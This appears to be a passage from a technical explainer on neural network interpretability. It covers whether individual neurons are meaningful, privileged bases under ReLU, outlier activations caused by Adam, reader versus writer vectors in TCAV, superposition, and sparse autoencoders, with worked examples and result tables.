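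To find out how common this is, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators looked at each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
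| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

This repeats Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with the controls it lacked, though on text and with a small sample. Random directions did as well as neurons, and the patterns were about equally strong, covering on average 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. But these patterns mostly did not carry over from one source to another. Across the four sources, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

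Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for the illusion. The four sources occupy largely separate regions of the space, separate enough that a simple linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's source. The top sentences for one direction therefore come from a different region in each source. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. The team checked this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped significantly more when annotators had seen a pattern than when they hadn't, though the overlap was small in both cases.

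A few unusual sentences also appear at the top of many lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons, and the 1 percent of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48 percent of the places in these lists. These outliers are like the corners of the square in the example. They don't fully explain the illusion, because it remained when the team left out the most distant 10 percent.

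The annotators also contributed to it. At least one of them saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, and some reported patterns far more often than others.

Some directions in BERT do have a stable relation to the text, but looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them. The team divided the sentences into five groups by their activation on a neuron and checked whether the frequency of each common word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single source, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It was true in all four sources for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The team recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would also be sensible for photographs.

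### What counts as a neuron in a language model

The BERT result may not be further evidence for random directions, because the 768 entries of BERT's vector are not neurons in the sense that AlexNet's channels are. No function like ReLU has just acted on each entry separately, so there may be no reason to expect concepts to line up with individual entries.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, obtained a similar result in the residual stream of a small language model, Pythia-70M. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds its results to. Instead of showing people the top examples, they used an automated score:

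1. GPT-4 sees five pieces of text that strongly activate a direction and writes a description of what activates it.
2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the activations on ten other pieces of text, of which five activate the direction strongly and five are random.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

On an automated interpretability score, the axes of the residual stream did no better than random directions, and directions learned by a sparse autoencoder did better than both. The score is a stricter test than looking at the top examples, because the description has to predict weak activations as well as strong ones. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores can fail to separate a trained language model from one with random weights, even though the random model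 has learned nothing for its directions to represent.

Language models contain neurons like AlexNet's in their MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected these neurons, and that it would be prudent to explore them fully before relying on learned directions, which have their own assumptions.

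*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) tested whether training makes the neurons of MLPs specialise more than chance would. The test randomised each neuron's weights by keeping the lengths of two parts of its weight vector but pointing each part in a random direction. The share of active neurons with a high specialisation score was higher in each trained network than in any of its 5,000 random versions. This compares trained neurons with randomised ones, not with other directions in the same layer, so it doesn't repeat the rotation test. But it suggests that the alignment Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet is not limited to convolutional networks.

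## Which axes, lengths and angles the network itself fixes

Later weights can undo a rotation of a layer's activations, so if the neurons' own axes are special, the reason must lie in how the layer produces those activations. The weighted sums could be computed equally well in any coordinates, but ReLU depends on the choice of axes because it acts on each sum separately.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that a network's operations single out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks fit many features into few neurons, contrasts these axes with those of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Nothing distinguishes the axes of a word vector from any other direction, so researchers have to find meaningful directions in other ways, such as subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". A privileged basis creates pressure for features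 to line up with its axes, but they often don't. The paper usually uses the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis.

### Changes of coordinates that pass through ReLU

We can test whether a basis is privileged by changing the coordinates and checking whether the rest of the network can compensate. Suppose a layer's two weighted sums are x = (1, −1), and we rotate them by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The results differ, so the rotation does not commute with ReLU.

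No other correction by the next layer's weights works here. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), so the difference between them is lost. If we first rotate them 45° counterclockwise, ReLU turns them into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0), which are still different. A correction would have to turn (1, 0) into both of these, which is impossible.

Swapping the two neurons before ReLU gives the same result as swapping them after, since ReLU applies the same function to each. The order also makes no difference when a neuron's sum is multiplied by a positive number, because ReLU(3a) = 3 ReLU(a). It does matter when the sum is multiplied by −1, because ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1.

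Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the complete list. For an activation function σ, they look for every invertible matrix A with a partner B such that

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

ReLU and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, allow only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. The S-shaped sigmoid function allows only reorderings. With no activation function, every invertible matrix is allowed, so the layer has no preferred axes.

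They also prove that these symmetries determine the neurons' axes. Doubling the first neuron changes the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8), and other factors change it to infinitely many others. Doubling only lengthens (1, 0), which lies along an axis, and reordering the neurons can move it only to another axis. The only finite sets of directions that all the permitted changes map onto themselves therefore lie along the axes.

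This theorem is a good reason to treat a ReLU layer as having preferred axes, but a much weaker reason to expect each neuron to represent one feature, because a network with one neuron that responds to both cats and cars has the same symmetries as a network with a separate neuron for each. Godfrey and colleagues call the theorem elementary and present it only as a potential justification for studying single neurons.

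The theorem also covers all possible inputs, while a real network receives only some of them. If a group of weighted sums stayed positive for every photograph, both before and after a rotation, ReLU would leave them unchanged and the rotation would do no harm. Fewer changes are permitted when layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, because all the layers they join must use the same reordering and rescaling.

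### Removing the activation function

To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the coordinates just before a ReLU. They froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The loss in accuracy, called the rotation penalty, was significantly larger for random rotations than for random reorderings and rescalings.

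This is consistent with the result for the retrained AlexNet, which lost only 0.2 points of accuracy after a random rotation. That rotation acted on the output of the convolutional layers, so the next weights could undo it. In the CIFAR-10 test, ReLU came between the rotation and the weights that would have to compensate.

A second experiment connects the symmetries to interpretability. The team repeated the network dissection test, which counts neurons that match labelled concepts, on three networks trained on ImageNet:

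| Network | ReLU at the end of each residual block | Share of interpretable axes as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
| ResNet-50, modified | no | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | rises |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most useful comparison because it differs from the ordinary ResNet-50 mainly in lacking the ReLU. It still reached 76.1 percent accuracy. ConvNeXt is a newer design that differs from the ordinary ResNet-50 in many other ways.

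The result fits the theory, but removing ReLU also left far fewer neurons that matched a concept. The flat line therefore means that the neurons lost their advantage, not that rotated axes became as interpretable as ordinary ReLU neurons. The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because the symmetries predict no preference for either set of axes. Something similar happened inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

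*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the same cause by moving the axes instead of removing them, using new activation functions that single out directions other than the neurons' axes. After training, the activations clustered around these new directions rather than the neurons' axes. This is strong evidence that the activation function determines where activations gather, at least in the networks tested. But clustering around a direction doesn't show that the direction has a meaning a person would recognise.

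### Whether separately trained networks share axes

If ReLU makes the axes special, two networks trained from different random starting weights might develop the same neurons in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by connecting the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. When the connection could be any linear map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at every layer but one. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference between the two networks, but the remaining gap suggests that some features are spread over different mixtures of neurons.

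*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) measures how well neurons match between convolutional networks, then tests whether gradually rotating the axes worsens the match. It finds that the axes agree more than chance would predict, even between networks with different designs or training images. The individual axes are evidently not arbitrary, though their agreement could still be far from complete.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for agreement between networks. It proves that the individual neurons of two networks must correspond if both networks are small enough for a hard enough task and each of two adjacent layers in one is linearly related to its counterpart in the other. This fits the ReLU result, since the linear relations between the networks' corresponding layers have to be compatible with the activation function between adjacent layers. The conditions are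 demanding, and large networks with spare neurons may not meet them.

### Unusual coordinates in the residual stream

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the residual stream seems to have no preferred axes. If we rotate the stream and adjust the matrices the layers use to read from and write to it, the model computes the same function.

If the axes are arbitrary, a feature should be spread over many coordinates. A feature of length 36 would typically add about 1 to each of 1,280 coordinates, because √1,280 is about 36. But large language models have a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

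They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. For example, a vector with 50 coordinates at 1 and 50 at −1 has a kurtosis of 1. Changing one coordinate to 10 and another to −10 raises it to about 23. Random directions produce coordinates that follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. (A value of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, but a much higher one shows that they are not.)

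Replacing LayerNorm with a version that uses one scale for all coordinates did not remove the outliers. LayerNorm had seemed the likely cause because it standardises the stream's values and then rescales each coordinate separately.

Another possibility was rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision. The model's forward computation no longer had any axis-dependent step, so Elhage and colleagues could test this by rotating the trained model's weights. The loss, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed.

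They then trained models that rotated the activations whenever a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. In one model, all layers used the same random rotation. The outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the rotated coordinates that the layers computed in. In another, every read and write used a different rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared from both. Both models performed as well as the original. So transformers don't need outlier coordinates, which seem to arise because many layers share the same axes.

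### The optimiser as a cause

After ruling out these explanations, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the model's weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), SGD changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, and the direction of this update doesn't depend on which axes we use to describe the weights.

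Adam divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (1, 1). In the rotated axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam turns it into (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes, not (1, 1). Adam's path therefore depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

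Caples and Neuhaus tested the explanation in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on LessWrong. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

The post calls this conclusive, and for that small model it is hard to see another explanation. But Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that Adam isn't the only cause. They designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam's calculation and rotates the resulting step back. They also changed softmax, the function that divides each head's attention among the tokens. Ordinary softmax makes the shares add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to usually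 puts its attention on the first token. Their version lets the total fall below 1.

The table gives results for a model with about 130 million parameters.

| Optimiser | Scaling in the normalisation step | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scale for all coordinates | modified | 140.0 |
| RMSProp, a relative of Adam | one scale | modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | one scale | modified | 5.0 |
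| SGD without momentum | one scale | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | ordinary | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | separate scale for each coordinate | modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam helps cause the outliers. The last three show that outliers can still appear without Adam if the model has ordinary softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate. With ordinary softmax, the remaining outliers are mostly at the first token. In longer runs at the same size, OrthoAdam without the softmax change left a kurtosis of 446.4 at the first token and 20.2 at the other positions. Replacing LayerNorm made little difference in the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, perhaps because Adam alone was enough to sustain the outliers.

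A trained model may rely on outlier activations even if it could have learned to do without them. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress these outliers, describes their extreme size as mostly an artefact of optimisation. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which removing single weights that generate such activations severely damaged language models.

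Adam also seems to benefit from having the weights in their usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains networks less well when all their weights are randomly rotated together, and that rotating each layer's weights separately does less harm. This is compatible with the rotated transformers performing well, because Elhage and colleagues rotated the activations passing between layers, not the stored weights.

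More recent evidence suggests that the stream's axes are special in a broader sense. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia language models that differ in their random starting weights and training data order, and measures how much better their coordinates match than randomly rotated ones do. At the start of training, the average advantage across five model sizes was only 0.003 and not significant. It grew most after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and was still growing at the end. Most of the agreement therefore comes from training, with little from the architecture.

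These properties don't make the coordinates good units of meaning, and those of Pythia-70M scored no better than random directions. An axis can be unusual because of its size, or because training keeps producing it, without representing anything a person could name.

### Why an equal mix of two neurons is not fixed

Even in a ReLU layer, where the network does single out the axes, it does not fix the units along them. Let a neuron compute

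h₁ = ReLU(w · x + b)

and let u be its weight on a neuron in the next layer, which therefore receives uh₁. If we double w and b, the activation becomes 2h₁. If we also halve u, the next neuron receives (u/2) × 2h₁ = uh₁, as before. Doing this for all of the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same for every input.

The neuron's image also stays the same, since whichever image maximises h₁ also maximises 2h₁. (If the search includes a penalty on unnatural images, the penalty has to double too.) But the image for a combination can change. Suppose again that a search can choose between images A, B and C:

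| Image | Original activations | Sum | Activations after doubling the first neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | (20, 0) | 20 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 | (0, 10) | 10 |
| C | (6, 6) | 12 | (12, 6) | 18 |

The direction (1, 1) selects C in the original network and A in the rescaled one, although the two networks produce identical outputs. In the rescaled network, (1, 1) corresponds to 2h₁ + h₂ in the original units, and the original combination, h₁ + h₂, corresponds to (0.5, 1). "An equal mix of two neurons" therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen the units.

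Angles change in the same way. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle. If they stand for changes in the activations, doubling the first neuron's activation turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 3/5 and are about 53 degrees apart. Two directions that seemed unrelated now look fairly similar, even though the network behaves as before.

Other methods depend on the same choice. A semantic dictionary ranks channels by activation, so rescaling can change which channel comes first. The random directions in a rotation test also give more influence to neurons with large activations.

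In practice, training narrows the choice. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours a balance between incoming and outgoing weights. For example, if a neuron's incoming weights (including its constant) have length 4 and its outgoing weights have length 1, the squared lengths add up to 17. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both lengths 2 and lowers the total to 8. Godfrey and colleagues mention this effect as a limit of their analysis. But the preferred scale comes from the penalty and has no obvious connection with how much of a feature is present.

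A simple remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation over a large set of images. The factor of 2 then cancels, and (1, 1) means one standard deviation in each neuron. This makes combinations comparable between rescaled copies of a network, but the result depends on which images we use, and neurons that vary equally may not be equally important.

Outliers make the problem worse in language models. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they share only the first coordinate. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction often accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in a model's middle layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their sparse autoencoders reproduced 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction. A distance or a percentage of variance computed from raw activations may therefore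 mostly describe one direction and hide errors in the others.

### Reading a feature and writing it

Suppose a layer represents two properties of a photograph, the amount of stripes s and the amount of grass n. Stripes activate only the first neuron, and grass activates both equally:

h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1) = (s + n, n)

The vector (1, 0) writes stripes, meaning that increasing s by 1 adds this vector to the activations. The same vector does not measure stripes alone, because its dot product with h is s + n, which includes the grass.

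To read s, we need a vector r whose dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and whose dot product with (1, 1) is 0. The only solution is r = (1, −1), which recovers s because (s + n) − n = s. If s = 3 and n = 5, the activations are (8, 5). Their dot product with (1, 0) is 8, while their dot product with (1, −1) is 3, the correct value of s.

The reader can't replace the writer either. Adding the writer, (1, 0), to the activations raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged, but adding the reader, (1, −1), raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). The reader and the writer would be the same vector only if the vectors for stripes and grass were at right angles and had length 1.

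Ordinary networks contain both kinds of vector. A neuron's incoming weights are a reader in the layer below, and its outgoing weights are a writer that adds to the next layer's weighted sums. Rescaling also affects them differently. Doubling the first neuron's activation turns the writer (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the reader (1, −1) into (0.5, −1). Their dot product, which is the amount the reader picks up from the writer, is still 1. The network's function therefore fixes this amount, but it doesn't fix the angle between two writers, which can change with rescaling.

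A sparse autoencoder also has two separate vectors for each learned feature. The encoder vector helps determine how active the feature is, and the decoder vector determines what is added to the reconstruction when the feature is active. The two need not point the same way, so "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. The formula given earlier for removing or doubling a feature's contribution uses the decoder vector, because the formula changes what the feature adds.

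### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, is a well-known method in which the distinction matters. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to measure whether a concept that people choose, such as stripes, affects a classifier's decision. It works as follows:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept and random photographs for comparison.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from one layer's activations.
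3. Take the classifier's weight vector, which is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a class such as "zebra", calculate whether a small step along this vector would raise the class score.
5. Report the share of photographs for which it would.

The classifier learns a reader vector, because its task is to detect stripes while ignoring everything else that varies. Step 4 then uses this vector as a writer, to estimate what would happen if the activations moved along it.

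In the example with stripes and grass, the classifier would learn a vector close to (1, −1). If the score for "polar bear" is a constant minus the grass coordinate, it doesn't depend on stripes. Its gradient is (0, −1), and the dot product of this gradient with (1, −1) is 1, so TCAV would report that stripes raise the polar bear score in every photograph. Using the vector (1, 0), which represents stripes alone, gives the correct answer of 0. TCAV guards against chance results by comparing them with results from vectors trained on random groups of photographs, but this would not correct the error because the error is systematic.

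The weights the classifier learns also depend on the photographs. If the amount of grass has a variance of 4 and each neuron has independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 5 to −4. If the amount of grass never varied, the best weights would be along (1, 0), because there would be no variation in grass to subtract.

Another method subtracts the average activation for photographs without stripes from the average for photographs with stripes. If both groups contain equal amounts of grass, its contribution cancels and the difference is a multiple of the writer (1, 0). If striped animals mostly stand on grass, the difference also includes some of (1, 1).

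### An inner product that separates concepts

The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule for calculating lengths and angles from coordinates. Since rescaling can change which vectors are at right angles, we might choose a different rule based on what the vectors represent. In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed such a rule for language models, called the causal inner product.

A language model scores a possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the preceding text and a vector for that word. The score for "queen" minus the score for "king" is therefore the dot product of the text vector with the difference between the two word vectors. That difference vector can be used to measure how much higher "queen" scores than "king", but adding it to the text vector might also change other properties, such as the language of the next word.

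The model's scores don't fix the angles between word vectors. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the text vectors, the angles can change but every score stays the same. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product in which concepts that can vary independently, such as male/female and English/French, are at right angles.

The same idea works for stripes and grass. The following rule gives both writers, (1, 0) and (1, 1), length 1 and makes them perpendicular:

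⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ + 2a₂b₂

With a = (1, 0), the inner product is b₁ − b₂, the dot product of b with the reader (1, −1). With a = (1, 1), it is b₂, the amount of grass. So the right inner product turns each writer into its reader, and we no longer have to find the two separately.

In this example, we could also get the rule from data. If s and n vary independently with a variance of 1, the first neuron has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The inverse of this covariance matrix has the entries 1, −1, −1 and 2, which are the coefficients in the rule. Park and colleagues use an estimate of the same form, based on the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. In tests on Meta's LLaMA-2, most pairs of independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under this estimate.

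This inner product depends on which concepts we assume are independent. If stripes and grass were correlated in our photographs, the inverse covariance would no longer give the correct readers. The method also relies on the last step of a language model, where each word vector has a known role. A middle layer of an image classifier has no vocabulary, so using the method there would require justifying another choice of data.

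### Which of the two vectors an image should use

The usual image search maximises the dot product between an image's activations and a given vector, so it uses that vector to read a value from the activations. The table compares three images from the stripes and grass example.

| Image | Stripes s | Grass n | Activations | Dot product with the reader (1, −1) | Dot product with the writer (1, 0) | Cosine with the writer |
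|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 6 | 0 | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Grass only | 0 | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Stripes and grass | 6 | 10 | (16, 10) | 6 | 16 | 0.85 |

The dot product with the writer is highest for the image with both stripes and grass, and is higher for grass alone than for stripes alone. A visualisation of what raises the stripes feature should therefore use the reader. For a sparse autoencoder, that means maximising the feature's activation through the encoder rather than the dot product with the decoder vector.

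Optimising for the reader doesn't produce a pure example of stripes, though. Grass doesn't affect the reader's score, so the first and third images score the same, and the finished picture may contain any amount of grass. If we want an image whose whole activation vector matches the pattern for stripes, the cosine with the writer is a better objective, and it ranks the image with only stripes first. The cosine has to be weighted heavily, because multiplying the dot product by it once, as in the activation atlas, would still rank the image with both stripes and grass highest, at about 13.6 compared with 6.

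This also helps explain why the cosine mattered for the atlas. Each cell's vector is an average of activations that the network produced. Maximising the plain dot product with that vector assumes that the dot product measures some feature well, which nobody has shown.

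## When a layer has more features than neurons

The stripes and grass example had two features and two neurons, so one vector could measure stripes and ignore grass. If the same two neurons also represented a third feature, such as water, no vector could measure water and ignore the other two. Such a vector would need a dot product of 0 with both (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only (0, 0) satisfies that, and its dot product with every input is 0. In general, the number of features that can be measured independently in this way is at most the number of neurons in the layer.

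An image classifier probably needs more features than a layer has neurons, since any texture, shape or part of an object might help identify some class. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra features along directions that are only roughly perpendicular. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so one feature also changes the readings of others.

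### A network that has to compress its input

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that training can produce this arrangement. Its networks take in n made-up features, compress them into m numbers, and try to restore the original values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is one feature. It is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that writes feature i into h, and the same vector reads it back. The constants b shift the readings before ReLU. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. (The numbers in h don't pass through a ReLU, so they can be negative and are neurons only in a loose sense.)

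The smallest case has two features and a single number, h, to store them in. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store both in opposite directions with W = (1, −1). If it stores both, then with the first feature at 0.7 and the second absent, h is 0.7. The readings are 0.7 and −0.7, and ReLU turns the negative one into 0, which is correct. This arrangement fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If both are at 0.7, h is 0 and so are both readings.

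The table gives the average error of each arrangement. For a feature it doesn't store, the network always outputs the average value.

| Chance that each feature is present | Importance of the second feature | Error if only the first is stored | Error if the two are opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
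| 10% | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Sharing works better when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. When the features are equally important, the two arrangements perform the same if each feature is present about 57 percent of the time. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much, that figure falls to 16 percent. The trained networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other as sparsity and importance changed, which the paper calls a phase change.

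Without ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the reading of −0.7 would count as an error. The paper shows that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Larger networks behaved similarly. In one experiment, networks had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. According to the paper, such neat shapes may well be partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but they don't measure how common it is in an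 image classifier.

### Three features at 120 degrees

Three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions end up 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. The table shows the readings when each feature present has the value 1.

| Features present | Activations | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
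|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature alone is read perfectly, two are each read at half their value, and three vanish.

These three directions can't be a basis for the plane, because a basis has exactly two vectors and gives every point exactly one pair of coordinates. Here w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = (0, 0), so adding the same amount of all three features leaves the activations unchanged. The point (1, 0) could be one unit of the first feature, or 1.5 units of the first and 0.5 of each of the others, or any of infinitely many other combinations.

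A unique answer requires extra assumptions, such as that amounts can't be negative and that as few features as possible are present. Every point in the plane lies along one of the three directions or between two neighbouring ones, so exactly one non-negative mix of at most two features produces it. Under these assumptions, (1, 0) is the first feature alone and (0.5, 0.87) is a mix of the first two. (If negative amounts were allowed, the simplest description of (0.5, 0.87) would be −1 unit of the third feature.) The answer is wrong if the true amounts don't fit the assumptions. For example, true amounts of 3, 3 and 1 would come out as 2, 2 and 0.

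We can therefore no longer use a single dot product to measure how much of a feature is present. The amount also depends on which other features could account for the same activations.

Superposition would also explain mixed neurons. If we rotate the three directions by 30 degrees, they become (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). The second neuron now responds equally to the first two features, which might be cats and cars, as in unit 55 of mixed4e. Each feature is clear on its own, but the neuron mixes them because its axis lies between their directions.

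### How to look for the directions

In the toy model, researchers can read the directions from W. In a real layer they have only activation vectors, and must work out both the directions and the amounts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write several methods for this as versions of one problem:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each row of A is an activation vector, each column of D is a direction, and Z holds the amounts. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Every method makes the squared error as small as possible, but each restricts Z or D differently:

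| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| K-means | Each activation vector uses exactly one direction, in the amount 1 |
| Principal component analysis | The directions are perpendicular |
| CRAFT | Neither the amounts nor the directions have negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | At most K amounts are nonzero, and a small network calculates them |

Principal component analysis can't find more directions than there are neurons, and k-means can't describe a mixture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied non-negative matrix factorisation to single photographs. CRAFT, a method for image classifiers, applies it to activations from many images, so its directions can recur from one image to another. Görgün and colleagues suggest using VITAL to make images for these directions. However, the factorisation only works if activations are never negative, which rules out most layers of a vision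 transformer. It also couldn't return the three directions above, because two of them have negative entries.

Sparse coding, an older approach, handles any activations. For a given dictionary, it adjusts the amounts zᵢ for each activation vector h step by step to minimise

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

It then improves the directions dᵢ and starts again. The second term, an L1 penalty, increases with every unit of activation, which pushes most amounts to zero. Solving this separately for each vector is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns to estimate all the amounts in one calculation, which makes it practical for hundreds of millions of vectors.

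Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a simple example, using a ConvNeXt network trained to recognise aircraft:

1. **Activations.** Run the photographs through the network and take the 768 activations at each of 49 positions in its final feature stage. Subtract the average vector.
2. **Encoder.** Turn each vector h into 8,192 amounts, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).
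3. **Decoder.** Rebuild the vector as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
4. **Loss.** Add the mean squared difference between h and ĥ to 0.01 times the mean of |z|.
5. **Training.** Adjust both sets of weights and constants to lower the loss, and repeat for 100 passes through the data.

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty also needs a limit on the lengths of the decoder's columns. Without one, the SAE could double the length of a column and halve the matching feature's activation, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve that feature's penalty. A common solution is to fix every column's length at 1. Many SAEs replace the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero.

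The one-step encoder can give the wrong amounts, as the 120-degree example shows. Suppose an SAE has found the three directions exactly and also uses them as its encoder weights, without constants. For (0.5, 0.87) it gives the amounts 0.5 and 0.5, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be. Other weights don't solve the problem, because no single ReLU unit can output 1 when the first feature occurs alone or with either of the others, and also output 0 when no feature is present. Sparse coding with a small penalty would recover nearly the right amounts, so a poor reconstruction from an SAE need not mean that its directions are wrong.

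### What sparse autoencoders found in image models

Curve detectors are probably the best-studied neurons in GoogLeNet. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation, but the known detectors don't cover every orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons, and tested them with artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

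This is good evidence that SAEs can find something real, because the gaps were known beforehand and the artificial curves test a specific response. Gorton also examined neuron 359 of layer mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that responded to both. When Gorton trained further SAEs with stronger L1 penalties, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-orientation detectors rose. The third feature may therefore have been a failure of the SAE, though this also means that the penalty affects which features appear.

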